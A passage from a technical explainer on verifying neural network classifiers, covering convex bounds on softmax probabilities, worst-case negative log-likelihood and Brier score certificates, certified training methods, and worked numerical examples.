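in which L is convex and U is concave. The points above a convex curve form a convex set, and so do the points below a concave one, so the points between them do too. The task is to find functions of the right shape that stay as close to the softmax as possible. Wei and colleagues derive two families, both of which break the softmax into simpler steps.

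### Exponential-reciprocal bounds

The first family starts by writing d_k for the difference z_k − z_1. Then

p_1 = 1/q, where q = 1 + e^(d_2) + … + e^(d_K)

For a lower bound on p_1, one needs an upper bound on q. The exponential is a convex curve, so it never rises above its chord. In the example, d_2 and d_3 lie between −3 and −1. Replacing both exponentials with their chords gives

q ≤ 1.0996 + 0.159(d_2 + d_3 + 6)

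The reciprocal of the right-hand side is a lower bound on p_1. It is convex, as required, because the reciprocal of a positive linear function is convex. At the centre of the box, where both differences are −2, the lower bound is 0.705.

For an upper bound, replace the reciprocal with its own chord. Write p_min and p_max for the constant bounds on p_1. Since q runs from 1/p_max to 1/p_min, the chord gives

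p_1 ≤ p_max + p_min − p_max · p_min · q

In the example this is 1.486 − 0.524q. This expression is concave because q is convex and its coefficient is negative, so no further step is needed. At the centre, the upper bound is 0.820.

Earlier work on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, used the same decomposition but replaced every curve with a straight line. Wei and colleagues prove that their curved bounds are always at least as tight as these linear ones.

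### Log-sum-exp bounds

The second family takes the logarithm of the probability first. Write r for log p_1, so that

r = −log q and p_1 = e^r

The function log q is a "log-sum-exp", the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and it is known to be convex. For the upper bound on p_1, replace e^r with its chord between log p_min and log p_max. In the example, these are −0.551 and −0.095, and the bound is

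p_1 ≤ 0.979 − 0.730 log q

This bound is concave because log q is convex. At the centre of the box it gives 0.804, compared with 0.820 for the exponential-reciprocal bound. The true value is 0.787, so the gap is roughly half as large.

The log-sum-exp upper bound is never worse than the exponential-reciprocal one, for any number of classes. Both are weighted averages of p_min and p_max. In the exponential-reciprocal bound, the weight on p_max is the distance from q to its largest value, divided by the width of its range. The log-sum-exp bound uses the same fraction with log q in place of q. Because the logarithm is concave, this fraction is smaller for log q, at 0.683 instead of 0.731 in the example, so the bound is lower.

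The lower bound is harder because it requires a convex function below −log q, which is concave. With two classes, there is only one difference, d_2, and the chord of −log q over the range of d_2 is such a function. The exponential of this chord is a weighted geometric mean of p_min and p_max, while the exponential-reciprocal bound is their weighted harmonic mean with the same weights. A geometric mean is never below the harmonic mean, so the log-sum-exp lower bound is at least as tight. (The last line of the paper's proof reverses this inequality, but it is correct in the theorem.) For two classes with d_2 between −3 and −1, the log-sum-exp bound at the midpoint is 0.834, the exponential-reciprocal bound is 0.827, and the true probability is 0.881.

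With more than two classes, −log q depends on several differences at once, so a single chord cannot bound it. Wei and colleagues offer two alternatives. One uses the original form of the softmax, e^(z_1) divided by the sum of all the e^(z_k), and replaces each exponential in the denominator with its chord. The other first subtracts the logit whose range has the highest midpoint from all the others. This makes most of the exponents negative, and chords fit the exponential better there because it is flatter. But each difference has a wider range than a single logit, which makes the chords fit less closely.

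Neither alternative has a proof that it beats the exponential-reciprocal lower bound, and the first one sometimes loses to it. At the centre of the running example, it gives 0.698, compared with 0.705. The second gives exactly the same result as the exponential-reciprocal bound here, because class 1 has the highest midpoint. The following table, computed from the formulas of Wei and colleagues, compares all the bounds at that point, where p_1 is really 0.787:

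| Bound on p_1 | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.576 | 0.909 |
| Earlier linear bounds | 0.701 | 0.844 |
| Exponential-reciprocal | 0.705 | 0.820 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.698 or 0.705 | 0.804 |

### How tight the bounds are on random boxes

Because a single point in a single box is weak evidence, Wei and colleagues ran a larger test on artificial data. They drew random probability vectors in which one class tended to be more likely than the rest, converted them to logits, and put a box around each set of logits. In the main test, each logit could move by up to 1 in either direction. For each setting, they generated 100 boxes, drew 1,000 random points from each, and measured the average gap between the true probability and each bound.

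The linear upper bound was surprisingly loose. With 16 classes, when the probability being bounded tended to be small, its average gap was at least ten times that of the constant bound. With 128 classes, it was more than 100 times as large. The running example shows how this can happen. When both differences are −3, the linear upper bound on p_1 is 1, which rules nothing out, while the constant bound is 0.909. The linear method puts a tangent line below each exponential, and a tangent that stays non-negative fits poorly over a wide range. When the logits could move by only 0.2, the linear bound was tighter than the constant one. Verifiers can also impose both bounds together, as Wei and colleagues do in their ensemble tests, so that a bad linear bound does not loosen the result.

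The log-sum-exp upper bound was consistently about twice as close to the true probability as the exponential-reciprocal one, whatever the number of classes. For lower bounds, using the better of the two log-sum-exp bounds shrank the average gap by a factor of at least 2.5 for unlikely classes, but brought no improvement for a dominant class with an average probability above about 0.9. This second case is common when certifying NLL, which needs a lower bound on the probability of the correct class, because a well-trained classifier usually gives that class a high probability.

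### Vertex-Softmax: exact answers for linear functions

If the quantity of interest is a weighted sum of the probabilities, there is no need to relax the softmax at all. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, show how to find the exact minimum or maximum of

c_1 p_1 + … + c_K p_K

over a logit box, for any fixed weights c_1, …, c_K. Writing y_k for e^(z_k), this sum becomes a fraction:

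(c_1 y_1 + … + c_K y_K) / (y_1 + … + y_K)

If every y except one is fixed, the fraction either always rises, always falls or stays constant as the remaining y grows, because the sign of its derivative doesn't depend on that y. The fraction is therefore smallest at one end of that y's range. Repeating this for each class shows that the minimum occurs at a corner of the box, where every logit is at one of its limits.

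A box has 2^K corners, which is far too many to check when K is large. But suppose the minimum is ρ. At every point in the box, the fraction is at least ρ, which means that

(c_1 − ρ)y_1 + … + (c_K − ρ)y_K ≥ 0

At the best point this sum is zero, so the best point also minimises the sum. Each term can be minimised separately. If c_k is below ρ, y_k should be as large as possible, and if c_k is above ρ, y_k should be as small as possible. If the two are equal, y_k makes no difference. So if the classes are sorted by weight, the best corner has the first m logits at their upper limits and the rest at their lower limits, for some m from 0 to K. ρ isn't known in advance, but there are only K + 1 such corners, so one can try them all.

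For example, how far ahead of class 2 does class 1 always stay in the running example? The answer is the minimum of p_1 − p_2, which has weights 1, −1 and 0. Sorted by weight, the order is class 2, class 3, class 1:

| Logits at their upper limits | p_1 − p_2 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.680 |
| Class 2 | 0.421 |
| Classes 2 and 3 | 0.364 |
| All | 0.680 |

The minimum of p_1 − p_2 is 0.364. Subtracting the separate limits in the table of ranges would give a looser bound, 0.576 − 0.245 = 0.331. Those limits can't occur together, since the minimum of p_1 requires a high z_3 and the maximum of p_2 requires a low one. The constant bounds are a special case, with a weight of 1 on one class and 0 on the others.

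Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared their method, Vertex-Softmax, with the log-sum-exp bounds on artificial problems that combine four softmax outputs. Vertex-Softmax certified 18.0% of 600 trials, and the log-sum-exp bounds certified 12.8%. Neither method certified any problems with 32 or more outputs, although Vertex-Softmax still gave tighter bounds and was much faster.

No sound method that uses only the weights and the logit box can give tighter bounds than Vertex-Softmax. Its bounds are still loose because the box omits correlations between the logits. If all three logits in the example always moved by the same amount, p_1 − p_2 would be fixed at 0.680, but Vertex-Softmax would still return 0.364. The method also handles one softmax at a time, so it can't require the networks in an ensemble to share an input. The bounds of Wei and colleagues can, because they remain functions of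 the logits inside a larger optimisation problem.

### Softmax inside the network

Transformers also use the softmax in their inner layers, to set how much weight each part of the input gets from the others. This mechanism, called attention, has motivated much of the recent work on softmax bounds. More layers follow the softmax here, so any looseness in its bounds passes through them.

Wei and colleagues adapted their bounds to this setting by replacing each curve with a tangent plane, which fits into linear bound propagation. The resulting bounds are still tighter than the earlier linear ones because they use a straight-line approximation once instead of at every step. They tested the bounds on a medium-sized attention network with 500 images of handwritten digits, allowing changes of up to 5/256 per pixel. The earlier linear bounds certified the labels of 30.0% of the images, and the best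 of the new ones certified 71.6%.

Replacing the softmax relaxation with Vertex-Softmax also helps, but how much depends on the task. For a small attention model that tells the digits 0 and 1 apart, at a radius of 0.03, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi raised the share of certified images from 20.3% with CROWN to 77.8%. For a model of the same kind that recognises all ten digits, the share only rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. (Both figures count only images that the model classifies correctly without any perturbation.)

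Attention layers also multiply uncertain values by each other, which separately loosens the bounds. If two numbers each lie in a known interval, their product lies below two different planes. Earlier verifiers always used the same one, while Liu and colleagues optimise a mixture of the two. On a six-layer model that classifies film reviews, this took about 85 times as long as the earlier method.

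Liu and colleagues also tested whether their better product bounds and the log-sum-exp bounds address the same problem or different ones. On a three-layer model, they measured the certified margin, a lower bound on the gap between the score of the predicted class and the highest score of any other class. The log-sum-exp bounds improved it by 1.18% on average, the better product bounds by 0.46%, and both together by 1.61%. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, so the two techniques complement each other, but even together they made little difference on this model.

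## Bounding the negative log-likelihood

The NLL depends only on the probability of the correct class, p_y, and it falls as that probability rises. Its largest value over a perturbation set is therefore minus the logarithm of the smallest p_y:

max NLL = −log(min p_y)

In the running example, the correct class always has a probability of at least 0.576, so the NLL is at most −log 0.576 = 0.551, compared with 0.240 for the unperturbed input. Since 0.551 is below log 2, the predicted label is also guaranteed to stay correct.

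### A linear objective

The joint optimisation problem for an ensemble needs a concave or linear objective, but −log p_y is convex, so a solver could get stuck at a local maximum. Wei and colleagues therefore maximise −p_y, which is linear. The input with the lowest p_y also has the highest NLL, so the negative logarithm of the lowest p_y is the worst NLL. The objective is still linear for an ensemble, because the ensemble's p_y is an average of the networks' probabilities.

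The logarithm magnifies looseness in the lower bound on p_y when p_y is small. If the verifier's lower bound is 0.01 below the true minimum, the NLL bound is 0.011 too high when the true minimum is 0.90 and 0.223 too high when it is 0.05.

For a whole test set, one has to take logarithms before averaging. Suppose two images have minimum probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their worst-case NLLs are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. Averaging the probabilities first would give −log 0.5 = 0.693, which is not a sound bound.

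### Bounding the differences between logits

Putting the softmax formula into −log p_y gives

NLL = log(1 + the sum of e^(z_j − z_y) over all other classes j)

The NLL rises with every difference z_j − z_y, so upper limits on the differences give an upper limit on the NLL. In the running example, both differences are at most −1, so the NLL is at most log(1 + 2e^(−1)), which is again 0.551.

Bounding each difference directly avoids the looseness of the logit box when logits move together, and the gain can be large. Suppose a two-class network computes its logits from a single hidden value h, which lies between 0 and 1:

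z_1 = 3h + 1 and z_2 = 2h

Class 1 is correct. Bounding the logits separately gives z_1 ≥ 1 and z_2 ≤ 2, so z_2 − z_1 is at most 1 and the NLL is at most log(1 + e) ≈ 1.313. But z_2 only reaches 2 when h = 1, and then z_1 is 4. The difference z_2 − z_1 equals −h − 1, which is at most −1, so the NLL is at most log(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.313. Only the second bound is small enough to prove that the predicted label is correct.

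*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) does this by merging the subtraction into the network's last layer of weighted sums. In the example, h has a weight of 3 in one logit and 2 in the other. Computing limits for each logit separately adds these weights, so the range of the difference has width 5. Subtracting the weights first leaves a weight of −1 and a range of width 1. Merging never makes the limits looser, because the absolute difference of two weights is at most the sum of their absolute values.

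With three or more classes, even exact limits on the differences can give a loose bound, because no single input may reach them all. Suppose z_2 − z_1 = h − 2 and z_3 − z_1 = −h − 1, again with h between 0 and 1. Each difference has a maximum of −1, so the formula gives a bound of 0.551. But the first reaches its maximum only at h = 1 and the second only at h = 0, and the true maximum of the negative log-likelihood is 0.408.

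### A quick bound from sensitivity

A cruder bound comes from how fast the NLL can change. Its derivative is p_y − 1 with respect to the correct class's logit and p_k with respect to the logit of any other class k. The absolute values of these derivatives sum to 2(1 − p_y), which is at most 2, so if no logit changes by more than δ, the NLL can rise by at most 2δ.

In the running example, each logit moves by at most 0.5, so the NLL is at most 0.240 + 1.0 = 1.240. This bound is valid but much looser than 0.551, because it assumes the steepest possible slope. The slope is that steep only when p_y is close to zero, and here p_y never falls below 0.576.

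The exact worst case over such a box needs no more information. The worst point lowers the correct logit by δ and raises all the others by δ, which multiplies every exponential in the formula by e^(2δ). If the unperturbed NLL is N, the sum of those exponentials is e^N − 1, so the worst NLL is

log(1 + (e^N − 1)e^(2δ))

With δ = 0.5, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Unperturbed NLL | Exact worst case over the box | Sensitivity bound |
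|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.130 | 1.050 |
| 0.240 | 0.551 | 1.240 |
| 1.000 | 1.735 | 2.000 |
| 3.000 | 3.968 | 4.000 |

The sensitivity bound is nearly exact for images that the network already gets badly wrong, but very loose for those it gets right. It is still useful for a quick estimate. For example, some architectures guarantee that no logit changes by more than the largest change to any pixel, so a perturbation of 8/255 adds at most 0.063 to the NLL. Multiplying the logits by 10 to make the network more confident raises this bound tenfold, to 0.63.

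### The same bound as a training loss

Training usually adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce the average NLL, called the cross-entropy loss in this context, on a set of training images. Certified training instead reduces an upper bound on the worst-case cross-entropy over each image's perturbation set. This bound is an NLL certificate, and researchers were computing such bounds for single networks several years before Wei and colleagues certified the NLL of ensembles.

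Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, proved that substituting bounds on the logit differences into the loss function gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Their theorem requires that adding a constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, and that raising a wrong class's logit never lowers the loss. Cross-entropy meets both conditions, but the Brier score fails the second. For example, if class 1 is correct and the probabilities are (0, 0.9, 0.1), the Brier score is 1.82. Raising the third logit until the probabilities are (0, 0.5, 0.5) lowers the score to 1.5.

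To find the limits, Wong and Kolter replace each uncertain ReLU with a triangle. Solving the resulting problem exactly for every training image would take too long, so they use a slightly looser limit that needs only one backward pass through the network. This is equivalent to backward substitution with a lower line parallel to the chord above it. Every step is differentiable, so ordinary training software can minimise the bound. Training a small MNIST network still took about five hours, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

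Gowal and colleagues made this much cheaper with interval propagation, which costs about as much as running the network twice. They set the correct logit to its lower limit and the others to their upper limits, then compute the cross-entropy. In the running example, these worst-case logits are (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), which give 0.551. Their training loss is a weighted average of this bound and the ordinary loss:

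κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case bound

Training starts with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, then gradually lowers κ to 1/2 and raises the radius to its target. With this training, 67.96% of CIFAR-10 test images lacked a proof of correctness at a radius of 8/255, down from 78.22% in the best earlier result.

Such loose bounds work surprisingly well. Gowal and colleagues found that the network adapts during training until the interval bounds become tight. Tighter relaxations give a loss that is harder to minimise. However, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) found that training with interval bounds strongly restricts what the network can learn.

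### Expressive losses

Newer methods mix the certificate with an attack. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call a family of losses "expressive" if a single setting, α, moves it continuously from the loss under attack (α = 0) to the certified bound (α = 1). The simplest example is

(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × certified bound

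They also tried averaging the logit differences before computing the loss, and averaging the logarithms of the two losses. All three versions performed similarly and matched or beat most earlier methods.

The best value of α can be tiny. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues used α = 0.004 in the formula above, so the certified bound had 0.4% of the weight. At 8/255 they used α = 0.5.

For α below 1, the training loss is no longer a certificate, because an attack may miss the worst input. In an example from Gowal and colleagues, 200 steps of PGD from each of ten random starting points failed to change the label of a handwritten 8, but an exhaustive search found an image within the same radius that the network classified as a 2. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) likewise describes expressive losses as unsound, though training with them produces better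 networks.

The interval bound remains sound for these networks, but it may be useless. For the network trained with α = 0.004, interval propagation alone could not certify the label of any CIFAR-10 test image at 2/255, while branch and bound certified 63.24% of the images. At 8/255, where α was much larger, interval propagation certified 34.64% and branch and bound 35.44%. Getting a good NLL certificate for a network trained with a small α therefore requires running a stronger verifier after training.

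### Why papers seldom report it

Wong and Kolter point out that their method guarantees a bound on the loss as well as on the error rate. They plot the loss during training on MNIST, but their main table of results contains only error rates. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers still generally judge certified training methods by clean accuracy and certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the label is correct throughout the perturbation set.

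Certified accuracy takes less computation than a tight NLL bound. To certify accuracy, a verifier only has to show that every difference z_j − z_y is negative, and can then stop. At that point it has proved only that the NLL is below the uniform benchmark, even if the true worst-case NLL is close to zero.

Certified accuracy also gives little information about what the NLL bound would have been. If a verifier can't certify an image's label, its limit on at least one difference is zero or more, so the image's NLL bound is at least log 2. A certified accuracy of 35% therefore means the average NLL bound from the same limits is at least 0.65 × 0.693 = 0.45. The average could be far higher, because the bound for the uncertified 65% of images can be arbitrarily large.

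De Palma and colleagues computed a sound bound on the worst-case NLL, but did not present it as a guarantee about the network's probabilities. They ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each logit difference, for 100 CIFAR-10 images held out from training. They did not let the verifier stop once it had proved the label correct, so that the bounds would keep tightening, and then computed the cross-entropy from those bounds. They used the result to choose α and to test whether a training loss works better when it is closer to the true worst case, and found that it does not necessarily do so.

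### The cost in accuracy

Certified training makes networks less accurate on unperturbed images. In Wong and Kolter's experiments, it raised the error rate on these images from 1.07% to 1.80% on MNIST and from 9.36% to 21.73% on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of small pictures of clothing. Their method could prove that no attack within a radius of 0.1 would push the certified networks' error above 5.82% on MNIST or 34.53% on Fashion-MNIST, but it could not prove any such limit for networks trained in the ordinary way.

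Giving the certified bound more weight lowers clean accuracy further. For one of their losses, De Palma and colleagues raised α from 0.003 to 0.01 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Certified accuracy rose from 61.12% to 63.70%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.93% to 79.95%. At 8/255, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered clean accuracy by about two points and raised certified accuracy by only 0.2 points.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, reduced this cost by training each network to imitate the internal features of a "teacher" that had learned from attacked images. For CIFAR-10, he compared the networks with their teachers, measuring certified accuracy on the first 500 test images:

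| Radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher (attacks only) | 88.23% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified training | 81.55% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Teacher (attacks only) | 78.16% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified training | 55.13% | 35.8% |

The teachers withstood strong attacks on more test images than the certified networks did (73.26% against 70.71% at 2/255), so their near-zero certified accuracy mostly reflects how hard they are to verify. At 8/255, getting certificates requires giving up 23 points of clean accuracy.

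Progress at this larger radius has largely stalled. Kaulen and colleagues tuned four methods equally thoroughly and found only modest differences between them. Interval training, a simple method from 2018, was still among the best for users who care most about clean accuracy. They also found that published results tend to be too optimistic because researchers often tune on the test images. Tuning on separate images always gave worse results.

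### The likely effect on confidence

These papers focus on accuracy, so we have to infer how certified training affects confidence. A simple calculation suggests that certified training makes networks underconfident. Suppose a two-class network's logits differ by s on every image, the right class has the larger logit on 90% of images, and training can only change s. Ordinary training gives s = 2.20, so the network's confidence is 0.9, which matches its accuracy.

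Now suppose an attacker can shift the difference by up to half of s. The average worst-case NLL is

0.9 log(1 + e^(−0.5s)) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(1.5s))

which is lowest when s is about 1.63. The network is still right 90% of the time on unperturbed images, but its confidence is only 0.84. A larger s would make the mistakes too costly under attack.

Real networks can change much more than the scale of their logits, so this shows only the direction of the effect. It is consistent with the results for the adversarially trained ResNet50 described earlier, which was probably underconfident even without an attack.

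## Bounding the Brier score with chords

The worst NLL depends only on the lowest probability that the correct class can reach. The Brier score depends on the probabilities of all the classes, and it is a convex function of them because it is a sum of squares. Maximising a convex function over a convex set is hard in general, unlike minimising one. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing each square with its chord, a straight line that never lies below it. The resulting bound is linear, so a solver can maximise it.

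### Why maximising a sum of squares is hard

The Brier score is a convex function of the predicted probabilities, so it has a single minimum over a convex feasible set but can have several local maxima on the boundary. Suppose class 1 of three is correct and has probability 0.2, while p_2 can lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 and p_3 is the remainder. At p_2 = 0.5 the Brier score is 0.98. A solver that moves uphill from there stops at p_2 = 0.6, where the score is 1.04. The true maximum is 1.14, at p_2 = 0.1, so reporting 1.04 as the maximum would be unsound.

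If the permitted values form a polytope, a region with flat faces, a convex function reaches its maximum at one of the corners. But there can be an enormous number of corners, and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case. Han, Li and Li (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Polynomially Solvable Convex Maximization*, explain that the difficulty depends on how many independent linear combinations of the variables the function uses. With one, it is enough to compare the function at that combination's smallest and largest values. With two, the problem is already NP-hard. The NLL uses only one, p_y. The Brier score also uses only one when there are two classes, since each probability determines the other, but K − 1 in general.

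The Brier score is a squared distance, and distances are also hard to maximise. *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization* (Knauer, König and Werner, 2013) considers how to find the point of a polytope farthest from its centre. This is easy given a list of the polytope's corners, but NP-hard when the polytope is described by inequalities, which is how verifiers describe the values a network can produce.

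Dey and Kocuk (2025), in *Convexification of a Separable Function over a Polyhedral Ground Set*, give a short proof that a single linear constraint is enough to make sums of squares hard. Take numbers x_1, …, x_n between 0 and 1 that satisfy

a_1 x_1 + … + a_n x_n = b

and minimise the sum of x_j − x_j². Each term is zero when x_j is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The minimum is therefore zero exactly when some selection of the numbers a_1, …, a_n adds up to b. Deciding whether such a selection exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard.

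A fast algorithm exists if the only constraints are that the numbers are non-negative and sum to one, but a verifier also has to add constraints that describe the network. These results show only that no known general method can be relied on to solve the Brier problem quickly, not that the problem is hard for any particular classifier.

### The chord inequality

Suppose a probability p lies between l and u. The chord of p² on this interval joins the points (l, l²) and (u, u²), which gives

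p² ≤ (l + u)p − lu

To see why this holds, subtract the left side from the right. The difference factorises:

(l + u)p − lu − p² = (p − l)(u − p)

Both factors are nonnegative when p lies between l and u. Their product is the amount by which the chord exceeds the square. This gap is zero at both endpoints and largest at the midpoint, where it equals (u − l)²/4.

In the running example, class 2 has a probability p between 0.042 and 0.245, so its chord is 0.287p − 0.010. At the midpoint, 0.143, p² is 0.021 and the chord is 0.031.

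For a single probability between l and u, no concave upper bound on its square is tighter than the chord. Any such bound must be at least l² at l and at least u² at u, and a concave function never falls below the straight line between two of its points.

The chord is also a special case of αBB, a standard method in global optimisation. *A Modification Piecewise Convexification Method for Box-Constrained Non-Convex Optimization Programs* (2022) describes αBB as making a function of x convex on an interval [a, b] by adding α(a − x)(b − x), with α large enough to cancel any downward curvature. Maximising p² is the same as minimising −p², and the smallest α that makes −p² convex is 1. With α = 1 the p² terms cancel, leaving the negative of the chord.

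### The bound on the whole score

As shown earlier, the Brier score equals 1 − 2p_y plus the sum of all the squared probabilities. Write l_k and u_k for the limits on p_k. Replacing every square with its chord gives the bound of Wei and colleagues:

Brier ≤ 1 − 2p_y + the sum of (l_k + u_k)p_k − the sum of l_k u_k

The right-hand side is affine (linear plus a constant). It exceeds the true score by the sum of (p_k − l_k)(u_k − p_k) over all classes.

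The coefficient of p_y, the probability of the correct class, is l_y + u_y − 2, which is never positive because neither limit exceeds 1. The coefficient for every other class is l_k + u_k, which is never negative. The solver therefore lowers p_y and raises the other probabilities as far as the constraints allow, so the problem needs a lower bound on the softmax output for the correct class and upper bounds for the wrong classes. Wei and colleagues include only these, which halves the number of softmax constraints.

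Leaving out the lower limits on the wrong-class probabilities is sound, but it can loosen the bound. Because the probabilities sum to one, the solver can only raise one by lowering another, so it may lower the probability of a wrong class with a small coefficient to raise that of one with a larger coefficient. Suppose class 1 of four is correct, z_1, z_2 and z_3 each lie between 0 and 2, and z_4 is always 0. The coefficients are 0.771 for classes 2 and 3 but only 0.293 for class 4. Without a lower limit on p_4, the solver sets p_4 to zero and the bound is 1.514. But p_4 is always at least 0.043, and adding this limit reduces the bound to 1.493.

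### The running example in full

In the running example, the correct class has a probability between 0.576 and 0.909, and each of the other two has one between 0.042 and 0.245. The simplest bound takes the worst end of each range separately:

(1 − 0.576)² + 0.245² + 0.245² = 0.299

This is sound, but those three probabilities add up to 1.066, so no forecast can contain them all.

The chord bound can take the sum into account. Its coefficients are −0.514 for p_1 and 0.287 for p_2 and p_3, and its constant is 0.455. Since p_2 + p_3 = 1 − p_1, the whole bound depends only on p_1:

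Brier ≤ 0.742 − 0.801p_1

It is largest when p_1 is at its minimum, 0.576, where it equals 0.281.

The true worst case over the logit box is at z = (1.5, 0.5, 0.5). The probabilities there are (0.576, 0.212, 0.212), so the Brier score is

0.424² + 0.212² + 0.212² = 0.270

The excess formula accounts for the gap between 0.270 and 0.281. The correct class's probability is at the end of its range, so its chord is exact. Each wrong class contributes (0.212 − 0.042)(0.245 − 0.212), or about 0.0056, for a total of 0.011.

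Most of this gap comes from using a separate chord for each class. Among forecasts that stay within the three ranges and sum to one, the highest true Brier score is 0.272, at (0.576, 0.245, 0.179). No logits in the box produce this forecast, because p_1 falls to 0.576 only when both wrong logits are at their upper limits, which makes p_2 and p_3 equal.

| Method | Bound on the Brier score |
|---|---|
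| Separate ranges | 0.299 |
| Chords, with probabilities summing to one | 0.281 |
| Exact maximum over the ranges, with probabilities summing to one | 0.272 |
| Exact maximum over the logit box | 0.270 |

All four bounds are below 1/2, so each also proves that the predicted label is correct.

Dey and Kocuk study ways to close the gap between the second and third rows. They add a variable for each product of two probabilities, and constraints that follow from the probabilities summing to one. With three classes, for instance, p_1(1 − p_1) must equal p_1p_2 + p_1p_3. Ten classes have 45 such products, so the problem grows quickly. The extra constraints may also tighten the bound only slightly. Dey and Kocuk prove that, for randomly chosen linear objectives, the probability that their simplest relaxation is exact approaches one as the number of variables grows. That relaxation uses one chord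 per variable, like the bound of Wei and colleagues, but its variables can all range from 0 to 1, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the Brier bound.

### When the chord is loose

The chord bound is tight if every probability is at one end of its range in the worst case. With two classes, this always happens over a logit box, because the wrong class's probability is highest exactly when the correct class's is lowest.

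The chord bound is loosest when the ranges are wide and several wrong classes share the remaining probability. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives the correct class its minimum probability of 0.6, and each wrong class can have any probability from 0 to 0.4. If one wrong class takes the whole 0.4, the Brier score is 0.320 and the chord bound is exact. If all nine share it equally, the score is only 0.178, but the chord bound is still 0.320. The bound is the same however the wrong classes divide the 0.4, so it is loose only if the network can't give all of it to one wrong class.

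The same thing happens in the four-class example, where the true worst score is 1.341 and occurs when one wrong class has probability 0.711. The solver instead maximises the chord bound by dividing most of the probability between classes 2 and 3, which gives a bound of 1.493 even with the extra limit on p_4.

A short calculation limits how loose the bound can be. Let m be the lowest probability that the correct class can reach. No wrong class can then exceed 1 − m. Since l_k is never negative, the chord for a wrong class is at most u_k p_k, and therefore at most (1 − m)p_k. Adding these up, the wrong classes contribute at most (1 − m)². The correct class also contributes at most (1 − m)², so the bound is never above

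2(1 − m)²

The true score where p_y = m is at least (1 − m)²K/(K − 1), by the inequality derived earlier from sharing the remaining probability equally. The chord bound is therefore at most 2(K − 1)/K times the true worst score, a factor of 1.33 for three classes and 1.8 for ten. This assumes that m is exact. If the verifier's lower limit for the correct class is too low, the factor can be larger.

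Halving a range divides the largest excess it can add to the bound by four, because that excess is proportional to the square of the range's width. If each logit in the running example could move by only 0.25 instead of 0.5, the chord bound would be 0.145 and the true worst score 0.143. The gap shrinks from 0.011 to 0.002, slightly more than a factor of four, because the worst point also lies closer to the ends of the ranges.

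### Splitting a range

A verifier can also narrow the ranges by splitting them. It cuts the range of one probability in half, solves the problem for each half and keeps the larger answer. This is sound because every input gives a probability that falls in at least one half.

Splitting only p_2 in the running example leaves the bound at 0.281. The solver moves p_2 to its upper limit, where its chord is exact, and assigns the remaining 0.179 to p_3. The true score of that forecast is 0.272, and the chord for p_3 adds 0.009. Splitting both p_2 and p_3 creates four problems and lowers the bound to 0.274. Further splits of the probabilities can't bring it below 0.272, the exact maximum over the ranges. To get closer to 0.270, the verifier has to split the logits, the neurons or the input.

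Splitting the range of every probability once in a ten-class network would create 1,024 subproblems. Branch and bound avoids solving most of them in detail. Kumar and Bajaj (2026) describe the principle for minimisation in *A Cubic Underestimator for Deterministic Global Optimization*. When maximising the Brier score, branch and bound discards a subproblem as soon as its upper bound is no higher than a score that some input has already reached.

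Kumar and Bajaj explain that αBB, and even the tightest convex bounds, generally have an error proportional to the square of the region's width. They propose a bound whose error shrinks with the cube of the width, and on 130 test problems it needed fewer pieces and less time than αBB. It would not help here because it corrects for changes in a function's curvature, and the Brier score's curvature is constant. Their method would reduce to checking the corners of the box of probability ranges, which gives 0.299 in the running example because the probabilities at those corners need not sum to one.

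### An exact answer for a logit box

If the logit box is all the verifier knows, it can find the worst Brier score exactly, without chords. The argument is short. Fix every logit except z_i, and let D be the sum of the other exponentials. The forecast is then a weighted average of two fixed forecasts:

- one that gives class i probability 0 and divides everything among the other classes in their current proportions, with weight D/(D + e^(z_i))
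- one that gives class i probability 1, with weight e^(z_i)/(D + e^(z_i))

Changing z_i changes only the weights, so the probability vector moves along a straight line. A convex function on a line segment is largest at one of the ends, so we can move z_i to at least one of its limits without lowering the score. Repeating this for each of the other logits shows that the maximum occurs at a corner of the box. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove this for weighted sums of the probabilities, and the straight-line argument extends it to every convex score.

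One of the logits is easy to settle. Raising z_y shrinks all the wrong probabilities by the same factor, which always lowers the Brier score. The correct logit is therefore at its lower limit in the worst case. Each of the other K − 1 logits can be at either limit, which leaves 2^(K − 1) corners. The running example has four, two of which are mirror images:

| Logits | Probabilities | Brier score |
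|---|---|---|
| (1.5, −0.5, −0.5) | (0.787, 0.107, 0.107) | 0.068 |
| (1.5, 0.5, −0.5) | (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) | 0.180 |
| (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.576, 0.212, 0.212) | 0.270 |

For ten classes there are 512 corners, which a computer can check almost instantly. For 100 classes there are 2^99, far too many.

Often one check is enough. The derivative of the Brier score with respect to a wrong class's logit z_k is

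2p_k(p_y + p_k − the sum of all the squared probabilities)

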